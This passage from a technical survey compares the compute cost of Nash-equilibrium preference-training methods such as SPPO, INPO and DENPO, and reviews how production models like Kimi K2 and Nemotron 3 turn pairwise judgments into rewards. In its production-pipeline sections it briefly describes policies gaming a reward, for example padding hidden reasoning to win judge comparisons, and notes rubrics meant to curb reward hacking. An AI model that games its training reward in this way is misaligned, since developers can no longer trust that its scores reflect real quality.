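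The number of comparisons SPPO uses to estimate win rates grows in the same way, because it compares each of $K$ responses with all the others. If each comparison gives only a winner, the standard error of a response's estimated win rate is at most $0.5/\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 0.25 when $K=5$. Halving this bound takes 17 responses and 136 comparisons, instead of 5 and 10. The extra precision probably doesn't justify the extra comparisons, because SPPO's length-controlled win rate fell only a little when Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from the selected pair alone. But they still used all the comparisons to select that pair.

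### The price of one round

Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter policy on 20,000 prompts, with the same prompt and response lengths as above. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and a training pass takes about six. Assume each H100 GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second on these passes and generates 10,000 tokens per second.

Generating one response to every prompt then takes 0.22 GPU-hours, scoring those responses once takes 0.13, and a training pass takes 0.40. One comparison per prompt takes 0.22 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter preference model and 0.89 with a 32-billion-parameter judge that outputs a verdict without any written reasoning.

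The next table shows the GPU-hours for each method, based on these figures. The last column is for a 32-billion-parameter oracle, instead of the 8-billion-parameter one, with each pair judged in both orders. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Method | Generation | Scoring and training passes | 8B oracle | Total | Total with 32B oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
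| Nash-MD | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| SPPO | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 20.0 |
| INPO | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 20.9 |
| GRPO, reward model | 1.8 | 4.3 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 10.3 |
| GRPO, all pairs | 1.8 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 55.8 |

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the cheapest round costs about $4 and the most expensive about $167. PPO and Nash-MD are cheap because they train on one response per prompt, which also means they may need more prompts to learn as much. Nash-MD costs the same as PPO because it saves as much by having no value model as it spends on the opponent.

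With the 8-billion-parameter oracle, INPO takes 1.4 GPU-hours more than iterative DPO, mostly because of the pairwise comparisons. If iterative DPO used the same ten comparisons to choose its pairs, the difference would shrink to 0.3 GPU-hours, which is the time for two extra scoring passes per prompt. With a scalar reward model, INPO would take 4.2 GPU-hours, close to the 3.9 for iterative DPO.

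### When the oracle dominates the bill

The oracle uses a small share of the compute when it is much smaller than the policy. Under the same assumptions, SPPO's ten comparisons per prompt with the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM would take about 0.1 GPU-hours, or 5% of the round's compute.

Long reasoning traces can also make judging a small share of the compute. Suppose GRPO samples eight traces of 10,000 tokens for each prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter preference model compares every pair of 400-token final answers. Generating and training on the traces takes about 117 GPU-hours, and judging takes 6, again about 5% of the total. If the preference model has to read the full traces, judging takes about 126 GPU-hours, more than generation and training combined.

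A large judge that explains its verdicts uses the most compute of the options. Suppose a 32-billion-parameter judge writes 300 tokens before each verdict, at 2,500 tokens per second. Comparing all pairs among eight short responses then takes about 44 GPU-hours if each pair is judged in one order, and 87 if each is judged in both orders. The policy's generation, scoring and training take 6 GPU-hours.

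In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu and colleagues avoided this expense by telling their 32-billion-parameter judge to output only its verdict. They estimate that judging every pair in a group of up to eight typically takes 1 to 10 seconds. Removing the cycles afterwards takes less than a millisecond. Judging 20,000 groups one at a time would therefore take between 6 and 56 hours, so the trainer has to process many groups in parallel or leave the policy's GPUs idle.

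### Ways to make fewer comparisons

**Embedding-based preference models** remove the quadratic growth without dropping any pairs. GPM, from Zhang and colleagues, processes each response once and turns it into a vector, so comparing two responses takes a few multiplications. Huang and colleagues describe HRC's computation as proportional to $(2d+1)K$, where $d$ is the number of circles, but that formula gives the number of values the model outputs. Nearly all the computation is in the $K$ passes through the language model, which an ordinary reward model also needs.

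These models also don't need to score each pair in both orders, because swapping the responses reverses the score. Zhang and colleagues report that models given both responses together remain sensitive to order even after training on shuffled pairs.

An embedding model summarises each solution without seeing the other, so the developer loses a judge's ability to read both together and find the line where they diverge. The embedding model also needs training on preference data, so a developer can't get one just by prompting an existing judge. The published accuracy comparisons are mainly with Bradley-Terry reward models, so they don't show how much accuracy the embedding model loses by not reading the solutions together.

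**A fixed anchor** is one response per prompt, and every sample is compared with it. Eight samples then need eight comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The training signal weakens as the policy improves, because more samples beat the anchor. If each sample has a 95% chance of winning, independently of the others, all eight win on 66% of prompts. GRPO learns nothing from those prompts unless the judge also scores how much better each response is. Training against a fixed anchor also no longer aims for a Nash equilibrium.

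Using a different anchor could also change the ranking of responses within a group, just as changing the fixed opponent changed Xu and colleagues' ranking of models.

**Sampled opponents** come from the current policy, which keeps the comparisons close. Nash-MD uses one opponent per response. DENPO compares two candidate responses with the same four opponents, for eight comparisons. The drawback is noise, since a response that would win 60% of comparisons loses 40% of the time against a single random opponent. This noise averages out over many prompts, so a developer with a fixed budget may do better to compare once on each of many prompts than many times on a few.

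**Tournaments** use earlier results to decide which comparisons to make next. Xu and colleagues propose a schedule that pairs a new model with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20, the new model needs five match-ups instead of 19, and the rankings agree with human votes almost as well as those from a full round robin.

That result doesn't carry over directly to training. Each match-up between models averages over 805 instructions, but a comparison during training is often a single verdict on one prompt. If the best of eight responses wins each comparison 80% of the time, it wins all three rounds of a knockout only 51% of the time. Knockouts save comparisons by assuming that a response that beats the winner of an earlier match would also beat the loser. Cyclic preferences break that assumption, so a knockout is poorly suited to a method meant to handle cycles. The rounds must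 also run in sequence, whereas a judge can compare all pairs at the same time.

**Ranking the whole group in one call** uses even fewer tokens. The judge reads 3,400 tokens for eight responses, about an eighth of what comparing every pair would take. Liu and colleagues found that training with rewards from these rankings gave lower Arena-Hard scores than training with pairwise win rates, 49.4 against 51.6 for their 14-billion-parameter policy and 50.8 against 51.9 for the 8-billion-parameter one. But the smaller policy did better with the rankings on the first turn of MT-Bench (7.38 against 6.89).

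Generating fewer responses per prompt may be the easiest way to reduce the extra work. Liu and colleagues tried four to seven responses per prompt and got their best results with six. A seventh response raises the number of pairs to compare from 15 to 21.

### Measured training times

Nan and colleagues measured the cost of each round on eight H100 GPUs. They used the same number of prompts as in the price table, and the policy and reward model had 8 billion parameters each. The figures come from one run of each method.

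| Method | Responses per prompt | Oracle evaluations per prompt | Generated tokens | Optimizer steps | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | 16 | 16 | 100 million | 217 | 1.57 | 12.5 |
| INPO | 8 | 20 | 54 million | 109 | 0.90 | 7.2 |
| DENPO | 8 | 16 | 68 million | 311 | 1.99 | 15.9 |

INPO's ten comparisons take 20 oracle evaluations, presumably because the reward model scores both responses in each pair. Since a scalar score doesn't depend on the other response, the trainer could score each response once and reuse the result. That would cut the evaluations to 8 for INPO and 6 for DENPO.

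DENPO uses 2.2 times as many GPU-hours as INPO, although it generates the same number of responses and makes fewer oracle calls. Much of the difference probably comes from training. The step counts are consistent with batches of 128 pairs if INPO trains once on the 70% of pairs it keeps and DENPO trains on every prompt twice, once for the policy and once for the adversary. Nan and colleagues describe DENPO as not substantially more costly than the baselines. That is fair for sampling and oracle calls, but not for GPU-hours.

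Under the price table's assumptions, INPO with 20 separate evaluations would take about 5.8 GPU-hours, and XPO and DENPO would take about 7 each. The measured times are 1.2 to 2.3 times as long, so these estimates are best treated as lower bounds.

### Matching compute

The introduction to the DENPO paper claims better results "at matched computational cost", but the main comparison matches only the number of prompts and rounds. Three rounds take 47.9 GPU-hours for DENPO, 37.7 for XPO and about 21.5 for INPO.

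An appendix gives more closely matched comparisons. After two rounds, DENPO already beats both baselines' third-round scores, with 320,000 generated responses compared with 480,000 for INPO and 960,000 for XPO. It also makes 320,000 preference queries, compared with INPO's 600,000. Making fewer queries would be valuable if people or a paid judge supplied the preferences. But DENPO's two rounds take 31.3 GPU-hours, more than INPO's three rounds.

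To match GPU-hours, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run to six rounds, which took 45.9 GPU-hours. The extra training hurt INPO badly, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 51.8 at its best earlier checkpoint to 33.8 at the end. DENPO scored 54.0 after three rounds, 2.2 points above INPO's best checkpoint. On AlpacaEval 2, DENPO led by 1.2 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 3.8 with GPT-4o mini. Single runs of these methods vary enough that only the 3.8-point lead is clearly larger than the noise.

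Extra rounds were also a poor use of INPO's remaining compute. A developer with 26 spare GPU-hours could have tried smaller step sizes, added new prompts or sampled more responses to each prompt. A fair comparison would give each method the same total compute, including tuning, and use it in whatever way works best for that method.

*Voting with the Graph* has a similar mismatch. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, GRPO on a reward model of the same size scored 50.0 on Arena-Hard, and training on cycle-free verdicts from the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 52.5. Both runs used the same training prompts. Under the length assumptions above, comparing every pair among eight responses with the larger judge takes about 23 times as much computation as scoring them with the reward model. Some of the 2.5-point difference may therefore come from the judge's size, and Liu and colleagues didn't test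 the reward-model run with more samples or a larger reward model.

Losses are much easier to compare fairly, because SPPO and the matched iterative DPO baseline that Wu and colleagues trained require nearly the same resources without any adjustment.

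## What production training pipelines use

Developers who publish their training recipes mostly use reinforcement learning that scores each response with one number. For open-ended tasks, some get that number from pairwise comparisons. None appears to have reported using a Nash equilibrium as its training objective. However, Moonshot AI's loss for Kimi K2 is nearly the same as SPPO's, and Cohere has trained a commercial model on a different kind of game.

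### From preference pairs to checkable answers

When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Later that year, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3, which also used DPO but added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Lambert credits Tülu 3 with introducing RLVR to instruction-following models, and DeepSeek R1 with scaling it up for reasoning. He says preference training mainly affects style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

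A preference game adds nothing to RLVR. If a program marks each answer right or wrong, every right answer beats every wrong one, so the preferences can't form a cycle and the policy with the highest reward is already an equilibrium.

Some developers now skip preferences during reinforcement learning, as JetBrains did for its coding model Mellum 2. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), every prompt in the training set has an unambiguous programmatic check, so JetBrains didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". It used a variant of GRPO.

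General-purpose models still need a training signal for requests where no program can check the response, and that signal is usually a scalar score. Alibaba's Qwen3 report (May 2025) describes a reward model that learns from human preferences and gives each response a scalar score. Google's Gemma 3 (March 2025) combines learned reward models with code execution and known answers to math problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) uses GRPO with a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes out its evaluation using a separate rubric for each prompt. Ai2's Olmo 3 (November 2025) still uses DPO, between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR.

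Moonshot takes a similar approach in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). Tasks with checkable solutions get a rule-based reward, and general tasks get scores from generative reward models that judge qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't overfit to one. In alternating phases of training, a correct answer gets no reward if it exceeds a length budget, provided the model already solves that problem often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, this shortened output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance.

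### Several teachers, one final model

Several 2026 pipelines train specialist models, then combine them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes a response and learns to match a specialist's probabilities for each token. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes five specialists, four for different kinds of coding and search work and one for general tasks. Each went through its own supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

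Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, follows the same pattern. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, describes nine teacher models, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning covered those domains and several effort levels, but doesn't name a method for scoring open-ended answers.

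In a pipeline like this, preference training probably shapes only some of the teachers. Even if one teacher reached an equilibrium that mixed several responses, the final model would have to copy their proportions accurately to keep the equilibrium's guarantee.

### How Nemotron 3 turns comparisons into a reward

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu et al.) calls pairwise comparison by an LLM judge the "de facto standard" for training on AI feedback, and names Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as users. Both developers report comparing responses in pairs, but "standard" is too strong because many other developers score responses separately.

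*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the most complete public description of how comparisons become a reward. The judge is a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which NVIDIA trained further on human preference data and synthetic safety data. It reads the conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, then gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, penalising the distance between each score and the human label.

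To train the policy, NVIDIA samples 16 responses to each prompt. It arranges them in a circle and has a judge compare each with the next, which takes 16 judge calls instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, so any fixed bonus the judge gives to either position cancels out.

If the two helpfulness scores in a comparison are equal, the ranking score $s_r$ breaks the tie. The first response gains $3.5 - s_r$, and the second loses the same amount. A response's base reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. With only four responses, the calculation might look like this:

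| Comparison | Helpfulness scores | Ranking score | Scores after tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4, 3 | 2 | 4, 3 |
| B, then C | 4, 4 | 3 | 4.5, 3.5 |
| C, then D | 3, 2 | 3 | 3, 2 |
| D, then A | 2, 5 | 6 | 2, 5 |

The base rewards are 4.5 for A, 3.75 for B, 3.25 for C and 2 for D. Without further adjustment, GRPO would turn them into advantages of 1.24, 0.41, −0.14 and −1.51.

The tie-break can leave tied responses further apart than responses the judge scored differently. If two responses both score 4 and the ranking score is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3. If they score 4 and 3 with the same ranking score, the gap is only 1. The rule works best when the judge gives tied responses a ranking score of 3 or 4, which makes the gap 1.

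NVIDIA then adjusts the reward for length. Shorter reasoning and shorter answers each earn up to half a point more than the longest in the group. The responses with the shortest reasoning and the shortest answer each earn another half point if their base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile. A good response that is shortest in both respects can therefore gain two points more than the longest one, half the range of the helpfulness scale. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy.

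The length adjustment addresses a problem that an equilibrium would not solve. The judge sees only the final answer, so a policy can use longer reasoning to win comparisons without being penalized for the length. Training to an equilibrium of the judge's preferences alone would not discourage this.

### Why this is not a Nash objective

Nemotron compares responses from its current policy with each other, as in self-play, but the reward is a helpfulness score rather than a win rate. The method is ordinary reward-model RLHF with two measurements per response, unless the judge's score for one response depends on the other or the two tie.

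The difference matters for the guarantee because two win probabilities add up to one, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Helpfulness scores have no fixed sum. A response that scores 3 against a rival's 2 wins its comparison, but it scores lower than both responses in a comparison scored 5 to 4. Maximising the score can therefore lead to a policy that loses most of its comparisons with some opponent.

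The circle also hides three-way preference cycles, because with 16 responses, no three are all compared with one another. Even if the judge compared all three responses in a cycle and scored each winner 4 and each loser 3, each response would average 3.5, so the cycle wouldn't affect their relative rewards.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA returned to comparing every pair of responses to improve the training signal. It used the same base model for the judge and averaged the scores in the same way. With 16 responses per prompt, each response would be compared 15 times instead of twice, which would reduce the noise in its average score by a factor of about 2.7 if the errors were independent.

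### Kimi K2's loss and SPPO

Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model from July 2025, comes closer to a Nash-based method. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critic reward", in which K2 judges its own responses:

1. Moonshot first teaches the model to judge, using public and in-house preference data during supervised fine-tuning.
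2. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
3. The same model, acting as critic, compares them in pairs against several rubrics and ranks them all. One set of rubrics covers the assistant's basic values, another discourages reward hacking, and a third comes from human annotators.
4. Training updates the policy with a reward for each response. It also updates the critic, using responses to prompts with checkable answers.

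For a response with reward $r(y)$ in a group whose average reward is $\bar r$, the published loss is

$$\left(r(y) - \bar r - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^2 = \tau^2\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} - \frac{1}{\tau}\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\right)^2$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses. If $r(y)$ is the response's win rate within the group, counting a comparison with itself as a tie, then $\bar r$ is exactly one half. The expression in the right-hand brackets is then the SPPO loss with $\eta = 1/\tau$.

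For example, suppose the critic puts four responses in a strict order and $\tau = 0.1$. Their win rates are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. Both losses then target log-probability changes of 3.75, 1.25, −1.25 and −3.75.

Moonshot describes the ranking but gives no formula for converting it into $r(y)$. Evenly spaced rewards from best to worst would produce the same update with a different step size, as long as the critic's comparisons contained no cycle. A reward based on the critic's absolute score for each response would differ more from SPPO.

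Moonshot presents this as reinforcement learning and doesn't mention a game or an equilibrium. SPPO's convergence results also assume a fixed preference model, but K2's critic changes throughout training. Moonshot adds a penalty for exceeding a token budget and an extra loss on hand-selected examples, and it trains on checkable tasks at the same time. Still, a developer can evidently train a trillion-parameter model with an update very close to SPPO's.

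For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot replaced this loss with one that limits how far each token's probability can move, because it found this limit essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. The new loss multiplies the ratio of new to old probability by $r(y) - \bar r$ and subtracts a penalty on the squared log-ratio. When the policy has barely moved, both losses raise the probability of responses with above-average reward and lower the probability of those with below-average reward.

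### Cohere's min-max objective

Cohere's technical report on Command A, a model for business customers released in 2025, is the clearest case of a developer using a game as a training objective. One stage of training used Self-improving Robust Preference Optimization (SRPO), which Cohere's researchers had developed. SRPO trains a policy to write a response and a second policy to revise it. Leaving out the KL penalties, the objective is

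$$\min_\pi \max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \rho(\cdot \mid y)}\big[\mathcal{P}(y' \succ y)\big]$$

The reviser $\rho$ is trained to improve on the response it is given, and the writer $\pi$ is trained to leave it as little room for improvement as possible.

SRPO's objective is min-max, but its solution isn't the Nash equilibrium policy. SRPO's reviser sees the writer's response before choosing its own, while the opponent in the Nash game has to choose without seeing the policy's response. The writer therefore gains nothing by randomising. Without KL penalties, it should choose the response that does best against its strongest possible revision.

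In the three-response cycle of Munos and colleagues (with $\epsilon = 0.1$), $y_1$ loses to its strongest rival 61.7% of the time, while $y_2$ and $y_3$ each lose to theirs 69.2% of the time. SRPO would therefore always give $y_1$, as does the Bradley-Terry reward maximiser, but the equilibrium policy gives it only 38% of the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, SRPO and the unpenalised equilibrium both choose it.

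Cohere trained Command A with a hybrid method, alternating SRPO with online reinforcement learning on a reward model. DNO and SPPO themselves seem to have produced only research models.

The table sorts the pipelines by how they train on open-ended requests.

| Model | Date | Training signal for open-ended requests | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K3* | July 2026 | Not named in the abstract | Reinforcement learning, then distillation |
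| Mellum 2 | May 2026 | None in reinforcement learning | Verifiable rewards only |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | March 2026 | Average score over all pairs | Pairwise judging turned into scores |
| Kimi K2.5 | February 2026 | Scores from generative reward models | Scalar reward |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | December 2025 | Average score over two comparisons | Pairwise judging turned into scores |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Score against a rubric | Scalar reward |
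| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Preferred and rejected pairs | DPO |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Ranking from pairwise comparisons | Pairwise judging, with a loss close to SPPO's |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | Score from a reward model | Scalar reward |
| Command A | 2025 | Preference pairs and a reward model | Min-max objective and scalar reward |

### Closed developers and public software

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about their current flagship models. Lambert describes cutting-edge research in this area as "often hidden within large technology companies". The companies' older publications describe scalar rewards. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT with PPO on a reward model, and Anthropic's constitutional AI work used a preference model's scores as the reward. Neither is good evidence of what the companies do now. Google's researchers helped develop Nash-MD and online IPO, so the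 company has the expertise to use them in Gemini, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

Game-theoretic methods are available in public software but are not prominent there. TRL, Hugging Face's post-training library, added a Nash-MD trainer in 2024. In late 2025, its maintainers began moving that trainer into the library's experimental section and listed it as a candidate for removal. They did the same with PPO and online DPO, so the move reflects their maintenance priorities more than any judgement about game-theoretic training. The verl library, which Liu and colleagues used for their experiments, has had an SPPO recipe since 2025, but keeps it separate from its core trainers.

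A developer can therefore try either method without writing it from scratch. Running one at scale would probably take more work, because experimental code and separate recipes tend to get less testing than a library's main trainers.

### Why equilibrium objectives are rare

The shift to verifiable rewards explains part of the pattern. Developers have moved effort and compute towards tasks where preference cycles can't occur, so preference training has a smaller role and they gain less from improving its objective. The shift doesn't explain why developers who still train on preferences optimize a score instead of seeking an equilibrium.

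Existing infrastructure explains more of that choice. PPO and GRPO need one score per response, which can come from a unit test, a reward model or a set of comparisons. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes using GRPO to train on many kinds of task at once, instead of in separate stages as NVIDIA had done before. Game-theoretic methods can also combine these signals, but a developer whose system already uses scores has little reason to rebuild it.

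Researchers working on pairwise judges make the same choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains judges that compare two responses. It converts their verdicts into scores with a double-elimination tournament, in which a response drops out after its second loss, and passes the scores to GRPO.

Compute is a weaker explanation than it first appears, because pairwise judging uses most of it and NVIDIA already does that. Comparing responses in a circle takes 2,048 judge calls per training step, each with written reasoning, and the judge uses about seven times as many parameters per token as the policy. In December 2025, NVIDIA said comparing all 120 pairs would take too much compute, but three months later it compared every pair for Nemotron-Cascade 2. Once a developer has the verdicts, using win rates instead of average scores takes almost no extra compute.

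Large judges complicate the engineering. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), which describes a training library from Tencent's WeChat, reports that using a generative model to supply the reward wastes time in two ways: swapping models in and out of GPU memory, and waiting for the slowest responses to finish. Both problems affect any method with a large judge, including methods that train on scalar scores. They are therefore a reason to prefer small reward models to large pairwise judges, but not a reason to prefer maximising a score to seeking an equilibrium.

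The small gains over DPO in published experiments are probably a stronger reason. Improving the judge looks like a more reliable way to improve results. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared two judges by using each to train the same policy on the same prompts with the same algorithm. The policy trained with the judge that had learned from people's written feedback beat the other by an average margin of 12.9% across four evaluation models. NVIDIA uses a generative judge because it expects such judges to generalise better than Bradley-Terry reward models and be harder to exploit, and it doesn't mention cycles.

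Developers rarely publish methods they tried and dropped, which limits what anyone can infer from the absence of equilibrium objectives in public reports. No developer seems to have reported testing such an objective on a production model and rejecting it, so the absence is better evidence that developers see no pressing need for these objectives than that the objectives fail at scale.
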